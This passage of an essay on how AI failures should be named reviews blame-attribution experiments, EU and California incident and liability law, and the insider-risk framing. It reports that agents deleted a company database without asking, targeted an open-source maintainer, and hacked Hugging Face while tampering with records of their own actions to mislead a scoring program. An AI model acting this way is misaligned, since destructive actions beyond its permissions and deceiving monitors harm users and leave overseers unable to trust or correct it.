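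A larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found little or no effect. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, all participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions on other topics such as jobs and safety testing. With 815 responses, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings, and was inconclusive on the other. For the articles on language models alone, the results on the user's and the AI's responsibility were also inconclusive.

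To check that reading could change people's minds at all, Hou and colleagues gave one group articles about AI catastrophes. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Yet their rankings of users and developers barely changed, so views on responsibility may be hard to shift in one sitting by any means. The articles were also general descriptions of the technology. A headline about a particular accident might have more effect on whom readers blame for it, and years of such headlines might have an even greater effect. None of these experiments compares "rogue" with a plainer word.

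What the AI did matters much more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user whose AI system made money by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the AI's blame rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. In a later experiment, they added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the loss as the AI. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People who see that an AI chose the harmful method can still hold its maker responsible, though they may hold the user less responsible.

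Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to blame that the law does not recognise. They asked 199 people to act as jurors and divide the fault in two of four invented cases. In one of the four, an AI system deleted business data. Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check, 36 per cent gave the AI itself some of the fault. One participant put 65 per cent on the AI in the data case because it had deleted the files without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company that deployed it. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again.

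One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The participant later assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company, 45 to the user and none to the AI. If the company had taken over the AI's share, its own would have risen to 55 per cent. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the change would lower the most that a victim with a $100,000 loss could receive from $90,000 to $75,000.

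In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user in this way. Part of that is arithmetic, because everyone else's share has to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found the effect in 27 per cent of the answers. This is the best evidence for the fear that blaming the machine protects the company. But it does not show that human-sounding language is the cause. Participants who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were barely more likely to blame the AI than the other participants.

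### Malfunction, incident and defect

Official documents mostly avoid "misaligned" and "rogue". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts from many countries wrote for governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour, such as invented facts, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The category is useful for separating unintended harm from intended harm. But it groups a wrong date in a summary with an AI that nobody can stop, so an engineer can learn very little from it about the cause of a failure. Floridi and colleagues would also object to the word "malfunction", because they think most so-called software malfunctions are design mistakes.

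The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so either a reversed comparison in a hospital's AI system or an unwanted goal would count if it led to a patient's death. The PocketOS deletion probably would not count, since the company got its data back within days.

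California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Three of the four kinds also depend on results: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind depends on behaviour, and covers a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

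Neither PocketOS nor the matplotlib case comes close to this threshold. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It injured nobody, but the agents tampered with records of their own actions to mislead a scoring program. Lawyers could dispute whether that program was one of OpenAI's controls, and whether a hacking test is designed to bring out deception. For this one category, a legal duty may depend on how the model's behaviour is diagnosed.

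"Defect" is the central term in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker is liable even if it was not careless. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older versions of a product remain under the old rules.

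If a product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, courts must presume that it was defective unless the maker proves otherwise, so an injured person does not need to find the faulty line of code or the unwanted goal. But only private individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have recovered anything for its database. Shambaugh could not have claimed for harm to his reputation.

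### Software liability and insiders

In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller proposes to rename AI safety research "software liability research". He thinks researchers have an incentive to find evidence of machine autonomy, because it attracts attention and funding, and that they design experiments to produce it, often by giving a model conflicting objectives. He writes that the autonomy disappears when one learns exactly what people told the machine to do. He wants researchers to study instead how particular products, such as self-driving cars, might cause harm, and who should bear the cost.

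Mueller wrote this in response to press reports that an AI had "bullied" Shambaugh. He asked whether the incident was a laboratory simulation and whether Shambaugh was connected with Anthropic. Those suspicions were misplaced, since matplotlib is a real project and the operator was running his own trial. Mueller also asked whether a human had told the agent to react angrily. That was a good question, because the instruction file shows that somebody had come close to doing so.

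The July incident is a harder case for Mueller, because investigators had the agents' instructions and transcripts, which made the unwanted goal easier to see. The new name would also narrow the research. Liability rules divide the cost of a failure and give companies a reason to prevent the next one, but someone still has to find out how.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026).

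The comparison with an insider works well for deciding what access to give a system, because security staff can limit the damage any one person can do without knowing whether that person is careless, dishonest or working for someone else. At PocketOS, the same approach would have meant an access token with narrower permissions. The comparison is less reliable for judging the size of a failure, because copies of a model can all make the same mistake at about the same time, which a company's employees hardly ever do. It does not help a company escape blame, since a bank whose cashier steals from customers still has to answer to them.

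### Which name for which purpose

The first report of an incident shouldn't need any of these diagnoses. "An AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face" names the system, the company and the event, and will remain true whatever investigators find. If a reporter needs a general word, "failure" is safer than "rogue" or "malfunction". Many readers will take "malfunction" to mean a broken part.

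"Goal-directed failure" is a more exact diagnosis than "misaligned", but an investigator needs test results to justify it. "Misaligned" is better for a lasting tendency in a system, as long as the writer says which definition applies. "Rogue" is best kept for Hammond's case, a system that has left its maker's computers and is evading control, because using the word more broadly would leave no distinct word for that case.

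Engineers need the name of the fault and its location, such as a token with too many permissions, a missing requirement or a reward for getting past obstacles. The PocketOS deletion may have involved all three. While engineers look for the cause, they can treat the system as an untrusted insider and reduce its access. Lawyers have to use the words in the statute, and in most cases they can tell whether "serious incident" or "defect" applies before anyone knows why the system acted as it did.
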